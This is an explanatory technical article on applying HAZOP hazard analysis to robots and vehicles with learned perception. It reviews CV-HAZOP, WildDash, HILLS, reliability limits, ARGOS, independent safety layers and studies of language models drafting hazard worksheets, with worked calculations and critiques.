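Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, did this in 2015 for computer vision in general. The team, from the Austrian research institute AIT, followed the light on its way to the computer. They divided the path into seven locations: the light sources, the medium it passes through (such as air or fog), each object, several objects together, the lens system, the camera's electronics and the algorithm. They then applied guide words to the properties of each location. These are simplified entries from their checklist:

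| Location | Property | Guide word | What happens | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources | Number | No | The sensor receives no light | The algorithm treats sensor noise as an image |
| Object | Texture | No | The surface looks uniform | A pair of cameras can't match points on it to measure distance |
| Several objects | Position | Spatial periodic | Similar objects form a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses one with another |
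| Several objects | Reflectance | Close | A nearby reflection looks large | The algorithm takes the mirrored scene for a real one |
| Electronics | Exposure | Less | The sensor captures too little light | The algorithm loses detail in dark areas |

"Spatial periodic" is one of the guide words the team added for vision. In the warehouse, it would quickly lead analysts to the rows of identical shelves, and the guide word "close" would quickly lead them to a polished steel door.

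The work took nine experts a year, according to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger. They paired 52 properties with 17 guide words, which gave 884 combinations. Since a combination can have several meanings, the checklist has 947 entries. Each entry describes a test image that someone can photograph or generate. EMC2 (2014), a European research project, presented an AIT tool called VITRO that automatically generates test images, together with the correct depth and outlines for comparison.

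To try out the checklist, six experts picked the 289 entries that matter for stereo vision, which calculates distance from two cameras. They then searched three well-known test sets for examples:

| Test set | Image pairs | Entries found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 194 | 76 | 26% |

An algorithm could therefore do well on all three sets without being tested on most of the difficulties on the list. The sets often lacked effects of multiple light sources, the medium and the sensor.

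The experts also marked the difficult areas in the images and ran six stereo programs on them. In every combination of program and test set, the error rate was higher in the marked areas than in the whole image, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23, averaging about 1.6. Randomly placed boxes of the same size gave results similar to the whole image, so the size of the areas didn't explain the difference.

This shows that the checklist contains real difficulties, but it doesn't show that the team needed guide words to find them. Vision experts already knew, for instance, that blank walls are hard for stereo cameras. The six programs were written by hand rather than trained, and the test measured errors in distance, not failures to detect people.

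The institute's next project did test learned components. In *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues used the checklist to choose road scenes from dashcam videos on YouTube. They grouped the checklist's entries into ten kinds of difficulty, such as blur, fog or rain, and dirt on the windscreen, and recorded how severe each was in every image. The collection has 211 ordinary test cases and 15 negative ones, including an upside-down street and an aquarium. A good system should detect that it can't interpret a negative case reliably. For a robot, this matters as much as accuracy, because the robot can then slow down.

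WildDash also publishes how much each difficulty lowers a network's score for labelling the parts of a scene. For three of the listed networks, dirt, drops and reflections on the windscreen reduce the score by 33% to 39%, and dark images by 20% to 28%. The measure compares images with no, low and high severity:

impact = min(low, high) / max(none, low) − 1

This formula exaggerates small effects because it can never give a positive result. Suppose a network scores 30 on images without blur, 33 with slight blur and 31 with heavy blur. Blur has done no visible harm, but the formula gives 31/33 − 1, or −6%. This bias is much less able to explain a drop of a third.

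Developers can also use the difficult images for training. Zendel (2022) reported in *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* that additional images from WildDash 2, a larger version of WildDash, improved performance in visually difficult scenes. Experimental classifiers helped preselect such images from videos, which are slow to search by hand.

The checklist can be used to measure how complete a test set is, but only for one difficulty at a time. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) warns that the number of combinations explodes in systematic testing. The 289 stereo entries alone form 41,616 pairs, and a network may handle a dark aisle and a reflective door separately but not together. The entries are also generic. "Too little light" applies to any camera, so someone who knows the warehouse still has to think of specific difficulties there, such as the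 hooded coats.

### HILLS and the development process

Some of a detector's mistakes come from gaps in its training data, such as a lack of images of people lying down, and a team can look for these gaps. ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles, recommends a safety analysis of datasets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) suggests HAZOP as one of four methods for this analysis, with guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong", and gives missing images of pedestrians at night as an example. People can write down what a dataset should contain, which gives the team something close to a normal design intent.

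A method called HILLS extends this idea to the whole development process and to the inside of the network. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* introduces it with an underwater vehicle that looks for its dock with a camera and YOLO, a widely used object-detection network. The analysts work at three levels:

- **System:** the user, the hardware and the data that passes between the parts. The usual guide words mostly apply here.
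- **Development:** collecting, labelling and preparing the images, choosing the training settings, and putting the finished model into the vehicle.
- **Inside the model:** the layers of the network. In a large network, the analysts combine layers into blocks, such as one that extracts features from the image.

At the two lower levels, HILLS adds five guide words:

| Guide word | Meaning |
|---|---|
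| Wrong | A setting or data value is wrong |
| Invalid | Data is invalid and may conflict with other components |
| Incomplete | A data value is incomplete |
| Perturbed | An attacker has altered the data |
| Incapable | Nobody can label part of the data |

"Perturbed" takes HILLS beyond ISO 21448, which excludes attacks. The following rows come from the underwater case:

| Level | Deviation | Result | Cause | Remedy |
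|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | No action | The vehicle follows an erratic path | The camera briefly sends no data | Add acoustic guidance |
| Development | Wrong label | Low accuracy | Someone labels images incorrectly | Check the labels |
| Development | Attack on data collection | Poisoned training data | Someone contaminates the images | Check where the data came from |
| Inside the model | Imprecise feature extraction | Wrong outputs | Too few layers | Use more layers |
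| Inside the model | Wrong feature extraction | Some units stop responding | The learning rate, or size of each training step, is too large | Choose a suitable learning rate |

The first row is a good HAZOP result because acoustic guidance can help the vehicle find its dock even if the camera fails. The labelling row is also useful, since an ordinary HAZOP of the finished vehicle would probably not cover the people who labelled the images. But the last two rows are training advice that applies to almost any network, and designers can't learn from them whether the vehicle will miss its dock in muddy water. Another remedy in the worksheet, keeping the network's accuracy for critical objects above "X", only restates the goal and gives no number.

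HILLS also tries to connect the levels. Its simpler method looks for matching guide words, so "no localisation" at the development level prompts analysts to ask whether it is connected with "no action" at the system level. This misses links between different guide words, even though "less light", for example, can lead to "no localisation". The paper acknowledges that the method works only in the ideal case where analysts use identical guide words.

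The second way is a Bayesian network, a diagram for calculating how the probability of one event depends on others. The probabilities in the example are illustrative, and the paper leaves open how to apply the network in practice. The paper also covers only one vehicle's perception and doesn't compare HILLS with an ordinary HAZOP, so it doesn't show how many extra hazards the two lower levels reveal. Analysts may stop before the lowest level if they can deal with every hazard at a higher one, which seems sensible given the rows above.

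### How often may the network be wrong?

If a team can't predict each mistake, it can still set a limit on how many the network may make. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, derive such a limit from a HAZOP:

1. The team finds the hazards with guide words and writes each as a chain of events, from cause to consequence.
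2. It joins the chains into a fault tree. The hazard is at the top, and the network's misclassifications are among the basic failures at the bottom.
3. It decides how likely the hazard may be, and works down the tree to find how often the network may be wrong.
4. It measures the network, and retrains it if it is wrong too often.

Writing out the chains of events matters because one deviation in a worksheet can have several causes and consequences, which makes it hard to turn the rows directly into a tree.

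Suppose the warehouse company accepts one collision in a million encounters between a robot and a person. A collision happens only if the network misses the person and a separate laser scanner fails. If the scanner fails in one encounter in 1,000, the network can miss one person in 1,000 and still meet that target, as long as the two failures are independent.

Dong and colleagues measure the network by the probability that it misclassifies a random input:

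λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx

Here x is an input, I(x) is 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Op(x) is the operational profile, which describes how likely each input is in real use. For a few types of scene, the integral becomes a simple sum:

| Posture | Share of encounters | Missed | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing or walking | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| Crouching | 9% | 1% | 0.0009 |
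| Lying down | 1% | 20% | 0.0020 |
| Total | 100% | – | 0.0038 |

With these invented figures, λ is nearly four times the limit, and more than half of it comes from the 1% of encounters in which the person is lying down. If the developers retrain the network so that it misses only 2% of people lying down, λ falls to 0.0020, which is still twice the limit. They would also have to improve detection of people in other postures or use a better scanner.

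To estimate λ for a real network, Dong and colleagues estimate how often small changes to each recorded image lead to a wrong answer, then weight the results by the operational profile. They judge answers against the correct label, because a network that answers "dog" to every image is perfectly stable under small changes but useless.

The estimate can be no better than the profile, which the analysts derive from images they have collected. If no image shows a worker carrying a mirror, the profile gives that scene almost no weight, so λ can be low even when an unknown situation is unsafe. The formula also assumes that successive inputs are independent, but a moving robot's images are not. The example above partly avoids this problem by counting encounters instead of images. The fault tree also assumes that the camera and the laser scanner fail independently, but a coat that reflects little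 light might hide a worker from both.

Someone must also decide what risk is acceptable at the top of the tree. Dong and colleagues found no commonly accepted way to do this for systems that learn, but they consider comparison with average human performance promising.

### Robots that take any instruction

The robot discussed so far has a fixed list of functions. A household robot that understands speech can receive an instruction nobody has analysed, such as "take the hot soup to Grandma", while a child is playing in the kitchen. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARGOS* that traditional hazard analysis can't keep up with such instructions, because it starts from functions that designers defined in advance.

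ARGOS starts from the instruction instead. Software picks out the key elements, such as "child" and "delivery", and looks up their risky attributes in a set of rules written by experts. For example, a child moves suddenly and unpredictably, and a delivery must stay steady. A language model then works out how up to three such factors could combine to hurt someone. In the soup example, the child runs in front of the robot, the robot stops hard, and the soup spills and scalds the child. Finally, the model writes a safety requirement that accounts for the robot's abilities and for standards such as ISO 13482.

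Like guide words, the attributes prompt the analyst to consider something specific. But the analyst uses them to find why an action could cause harm even when it goes right, rather than how it could go wrong.

Chen and colleagues expanded 48 starting scenes into 365 hazard scenarios. Three people then rated a sample of 108 scenarios from ARGOS and two simpler methods, without knowing which method had produced each one. Their average scores out of ten were:

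| Method | Physically realistic | Reveals rare risks | Helps in writing requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGOS | 7.94 | 7.26 | 7.34 |
| Language model alone | 6.97 | 6.43 | 6.49 |
| Language model told to reason step by step | 7.34 | 5.29 | 5.46 |

Step-by-step reasoning tended to repeat the same obvious danger. For one delivery of hot water, it listed variations of slipping six times.

ARGOS scored best, but it led the plain language model by less than one point, and individual ratings varied by more than two. If the sample contained 36 scenarios from each method, a difference of that size could be due to chance. A second language model, used as a judge, also preferred ARGOS, but its scores were about 1.5 points higher than the human raters' scores. For the finished safety requirements, Chen and colleagues report only scores from a language model. These scores don't measure what share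 of the real dangers ARGOS finds, because nobody compared its scenarios with a complete list of dangers or with accidents.

Some of the requirements also need another look. To prevent the soup from spilling, ARGOS limits how hard the robot may brake, but this makes the robot more likely to hit the child. For a robot travelling at 1 metre per second with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the stopping-distance formula gives 0.53 metres if it brakes at 1.5 m/s², but 1.2 metres at 0.5 m/s². If the robot carries the soup at half the speed, it can brake at the gentler rate and stop in 0.35 metres. A team that applied "late" and "less" to the new requirement would have a good chance of noticing this conflict.

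In another scene, a robot holds a rose near a balloon. The simpler method limits the robot's speed, while ARGOS limits the force instead, because the thorns can burst the balloon at any speed. A thorn needs very little force to burst a balloon, so keeping the rose away would be safer.

The expert rules are also a limit. If they contain nothing about thorns, the language model has to identify that hazard without help. A HAZOP team could instead study the robot's physical actions, such as driving, gripping, lifting, pouring and releasing. Every instruction has to use some of these actions, so the list is finite again. "More" grip force breaks a glass, and "early" release drops it. The team would still need to know what the robot might be holding, and a list of attributes like the one in ARGOS could help.

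### A simple safety layer outside the learned part

Many engineers would rather not depend on the network for safety. EHS Today's opinion piece *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) argues for a safety system independent of the robot's AI navigation. Salay and colleagues doubted that better training data alone could make a learned component reliable enough for the higher ASIL ratings. They suggested having the component choose only from a "safety envelope", a set of actions known to be safe.

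In the warehouse, a laser scanner could slow the robot whenever anything is within 2 metres and stop it if anything is within 1 metre. The scanner doesn't need to distinguish people from crates. The team can state the scanner's intended behaviour exactly, apply "no", "late" and "part of" in the usual way, and test the answers. If the network can't interfere with the scanner, developers can then retrain the network without repeating this analysis, as with other software updates.

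A rough calculation shows why this is attractive. The standard for driverless industrial trucks requires person detection to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a robot meets ten people an hour and its network misses one in 1,000, it misses someone every 100 hours on average. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the standard counts failures of the control system rather than scenes that it handles badly, but a 10,000-fold gap is hard to close with more training images.

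Adding a second detector is a weaker solution. Salay and colleagues propose using two pedestrian detectors with different models and training sets, so that a disagreement reveals a possible mistake. But if neither training set contains people lying down, both detectors may miss a person lying in the aisle.

Because the simple layer stops a robot for every object, the robot can't squeeze past a shelf, and two robots may stop for each other and never move again. In *Day 3｜模型已經做出決定，為什麼硬體前還要再加一道安全層？*, a Chinese-language blog post about safety layers for robots, joycechen108 (2026) describes this deadlock and recommends deciding in advance which robot gives way and when to call a person. On a motorway, stopping for every object would itself be dangerous, so a car has to tell a plastic bag from a child.

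The layer also protects only against dangers it can measure. The blog post lists four kinds of limit: on speed and joint movement, on distance from people and forbidden areas, on the state of the hardware, and on what the task allows. The first two are fairly easy to express as numbers. The last may require the robot to understand the scene, such as when it has to decide whether it may open its gripper. A laser scanner at ankle height can't detect that a cup contains bleach, that the person reaching for it is a child, or that a patient is leaning on the robot and will fall if it stops.

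For these hazards, designers can sometimes change the task so that a simple check is enough. A household robot could carry hot liquids only in a closed container, and a hospital robot could have a force sensor in its handle to detect a patient's weight. If no change is possible, safety depends on the network, and the designers need test images of the difficult scenes and a limit on how often the network may be wrong.

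## Can language models carry out the study?

Much of a HAZOP is repetitive work. The aFAS database produced 21,312 combinations of modes, malfunctions and scenes, and the SAPHARI analyst, working alone, went through 2,520 deviations. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to answer prompts, isn't subject to fatigue and costs very little to run. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used one to write worksheets dozens of pages long for about one US cent each.

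### Which steps a model could take over

An ordinary program can list the deviations by pairing every function with every guide word, so this step doesn't need a language model. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that does the equivalent for STPA, creating an empty slot for each command and each of the four ways it can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why that combination doesn't apply, so it can't skip one, although it can still wrongly mark one as not applicable. But the slots cover only what is on the list, a limit Chen and colleagues also see in other hazard-analysis tools built on language models.

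A language model could save analysts the most thinking time by proposing causes and consequences. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that models become more practical when analysts split the work into clearly defined sub-tasks. A HAZOP already splits the work this way, since analysts ask narrow questions such as "what could make braking late?" instead of "what could go wrong with this robot?"

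Rating the risk is harder to automate. A program can look up the ASIL, but only after someone has judged the severity, exposure and controllability.

Software can also check a finished worksheet. Tetteh and colleagues' tool searches the text for eight kinds of problem, such as unverified standards and requirements too vague to test. It doesn't produce a PDF until someone fixes the errors or gives a written reason for overriding them. A language model could also look for contradictions, such as the two severity ratings that the aFAS team gave to the same collision. But none of these checks would show that the whole team had forgotten about workers on crutches.

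### Drafting a worksheet

Lee and colleagues tested whether models could do a whole HAZOP without human help. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same prompt and the same diagram of a plant's pipes and instruments, then compared the results with a worksheet prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

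Both results can be true because similar wording can describe very different events. In the refuelling example, the effect of a closed valve depends on whether the valve is before or after the pump, so writing "before" instead of "after" makes the row wrong while barely changing its text.

Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate, about 13 of those would be valid, and an engineer would have to recognise more than 20 as wrong. Most of the safeguards the models suggested were procedures. For the warehouse robot, a similar bias would mean more rows recommending training people to keep clear and fewer recommending a second sensor. These models date from 2024, and today's are much stronger.

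In 2024, Kranz, Schirmer and colleagues used GPT-4 to support HAZOP studies of people and robots working together. *SmartPilot* (2025), a paper on AI assistants in factories, describes such assistants as identifying hazards and their causes and proposing remedies for safety experts, but gives no success rate. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) group the GPT-4 study with other work that shows potential to save effort but consists mainly of case studies.

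Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, tried a more structured tool on a small collaborative manufacturing case. The tool looked up relevant documents and worked through the analysis in phases. It identified hazards better than an ordinary language model and took less of the experts' time than a workshop, but its list was less complete than one experts made alone.

Studies of STPA have had similar results. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyse a car's automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They found it too unreliable to use on its own, but thought it might outperform human experts in a carefully designed process. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini were used on their own.

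### SAFARI: 3,000 cases of one malfunction

SAFARI is a much larger test, but it covers the HARA rather than the HAZOP. Wu and colleagues collected 3,000 cases from car-industry workshops led by certified safety engineers. In every case, the car produces unrequested drive torque, while the road, weather, speeds and people nearby vary. The team tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 1,000 of the cases and gave them three solved examples each time.

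The models first had to describe the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the people at risk. Another language model scored the answers against the experts' text, and Wu and colleagues converted the scores to a scale from 0 to 1. With the solved examples alone, every model scored at least 0.95 for naming the people at risk. Naming them was fairly easy because the input already lists the other road users and indicates whether the car has a driver.

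The best score for the chain of events that leads to the accident was only 0.2. Wu and colleagues say the models generally described hazardous events well, which is hard to reconcile with that score. In one example, the experts described a car going downhill and hitting a vehicle that had been 33 metres ahead. The model wrote that the car accelerated on a straight urban road and hit the vehicle ahead, leaving out the slope and the distance.

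The models then had to rate the risk. Wu and colleagues measured the ASIL ratings with a score called macro-F1, which they calculate in two steps:

1. For each rating, such as ASIL C, they find the precision P, the share of the model's C ratings that are correct, and the recall R, the share of true C cases that the model rated C. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R).
2. They average the F1 scores of all the ratings, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. A perfect model scores 1.

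Suppose 70 of 100 cases are QM, 15 are ASIL A, 10 are B and 5 are C. A program that always answers "QM" would be right 70% of the time. Its F1 score would be 0.82 for QM but zero for the other three ratings, so its macro-F1 would be 0.82/4, or about 0.21. GPT-5.5, the best model in SAFARI, had a macro-F1 of 0.261 and got 41.5% of the ASILs right.

Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules to compare with the models. One rule sets severity to S3 if the other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist, and otherwise bases it on the difference in speed. They tested each model with and without an instruction to write out its reasoning, which gave 18 sets of results. The rules beat 12 of the 18 sets on severity and 13 on controllability, but only five on the final ASIL and none on exposure.

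### Why written reasoning made the ratings worse

The instruction to reason in writing raised the share of ASIL A, B and C cases that the models wrongly rated as QM from 14.9% to 41.0%. For ASIL C, the highest level in the test, the share rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

Overall accuracy rose for at least six of the nine models at the same time, probably because many cases really are QM. A company that looked only at accuracy could therefore choose the more dangerous setting. Written reasoning did help eight of the nine models estimate how long a fault can last before it becomes dangerous.

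Controllability was especially difficult to rate. In one case, a fault occurs while a car is slowing down at 40 km/h and someone is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts chose C1, which gives ASIL B, but the model chose C3, which gives ASIL D. This error would make the project more expensive, while wrongly assigning QM could leave someone unprotected.

The right answer isn't obvious, though, because it depends on the strength of the unwanted acceleration, which the scenario doesn't give. If the driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², as the aFAS team assumed, the car needs about 27 metres to stop. But if the fault makes the car accelerate at 2 m/s² until the driver brakes, it needs about 35.5 metres and reaches the crossing. Two engineers reviewed every case and agreed on about 90% of the ratings, but they might have agreed less if they had rated the cases from scratch instead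 of reviewing existing ratings.

SAFARI doesn't show how well models find malfunctions, since it gives them the malfunction at the start. It also covers road vehicles, not robots, and companies have released stronger models since. Some indirect evidence suggests that stronger models would help. Tetteh and colleagues had their STPA tool analyse its own design and counted how many of 29 safety principles appeared in the result. With two strong models together, 26 appeared, and with a weaker pair, 15 did. But the count comes from a search for matching words, so a bad analysis could score as well as a good one if it mentioned the same topics.

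### How a draft affects the people who check it

The usual plan is for the model to write a draft and an engineer to correct it. In the University of York's *Part one*, a guide to analysing failures with language models, the draft is a "straw man" for the analyst to improve. Siddique (2026) argues in *The Competence Shadow* that even a draft with no errors can make the final analysis worse, because the engineer becomes less likely to find what is missing.

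Siddique describes four reasons for this, using a robot that cares for elderly people at home as an example:

| What happens | Search ability that remains |
|---|---|
| The draft covers collisions and mechanical failures, so the engineer is less likely to think of a user with dementia who doesn't understand a warning | 80% |
| Checking the draft takes up most of the time for finding new hazards | 30% |
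| The engineer finds a hazard that isn't in the draft, doubts it and drops it | 70% |
| Managers see how fast the draft appeared and shorten the schedule | 60% |

Multiplying these gives 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10%. Siddique supposes that, working alone, the engineer would find 85% of all hazards and the model 65%. With a tenth of their usual ability, the engineer finds about 9% of the hazards that the model missed. Together they find 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.09, or 68%, which is less than the 85% the engineer would find alone.

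Siddique compares this with three other ways of working:

| Way of working | People | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a draft and a person reviews it | 1 | 68% |
| The model only does formatting, cross-references and similar tasks | 1 | 84% |
| People and the model work separately, then a lead analyst combines the results | 3 | 88% |
| A person does the analysis first, then the model looks for gaps | 1 | 90% |

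These percentages are calculated from assumed values. Siddique calls the values illustrative and says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The observed evidence comes from other fields, including research on people who rely too much on automation and an experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks the AI was not good at. Fujiwara and colleagues, who study the analysis of human error, say that researchers have paid too little attention to how generative AI changes analysts' reasoning.

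The comparison also isn't quite fair, because separate work gets three people and the draft gets one reviewer. With three people each, Siddique's formula gives 73% for the draft and 88% for separate work. With one person each, it gives 68% and 84%. Separate work is still well ahead, but the gap is about 16 percentage points instead of 20.

The threshold is also wrong. Siddique says that starting with a draft does no harm if the model finds at least 74% of the hazards, but the paper's own formula gives 84%.

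The 30% figure for time is probably the most doubtful assumption. An engineer with 30% of the usual time may find more than 30% of the usual hazards, because engineers tend to find the easiest ones first. Given Siddique's other figures, the draft does no harm as long as the reviewer finds at least 57% of the hazards that the model missed. Researchers could measure this share by removing known hazards from a draft and counting how many the reviewers find.

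### The case for a second search

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that people shouldn't dismiss an AI assistant as unsafe just because it finds only 60% to 70% of hazards. A hazard goes unnoticed only if the person and the AI both miss it. If a person finds 80% and the AI finds 70%, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, compared with 20% for the person alone. The paper acknowledges that the benefit depends on people acting on the AI's suggestions and not becoming complacent.

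Siddique's formula gives a similarly good result, 95%, if the draft doesn't affect the reviewer's ability. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much the draft affects the reviewer.

The benefit also depends on whether the person and the model miss different hazards. A worker in the cold store knows about the hooded coats, and a model may bring up a similar accident in another industry, so each could find hazards that the other misses. But a model trained on the same textbooks that an engineer studied may have the same gaps as the engineer. If the person misses 20% of the hazards and the model misses 60% of those, together they miss 12% of all the hazards, compared with 6% if the model misses only 30% of those.

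A HAZOP team can hold its sessions as usual, then give the model the finished worksheet and ask for missing deviations and causes. This provides a second search without starting from a draft, but it doesn't shorten the sessions, so it gives up much of the saving that made a model attractive. The team also has to sort through the suggestions. At the validity rates Lee and colleagues found, there would be roughly two to four wrong suggestions for every valid one, though a newer model may do better. The team could try this on two or three functions first to see whether the valid suggestions are worth the time.
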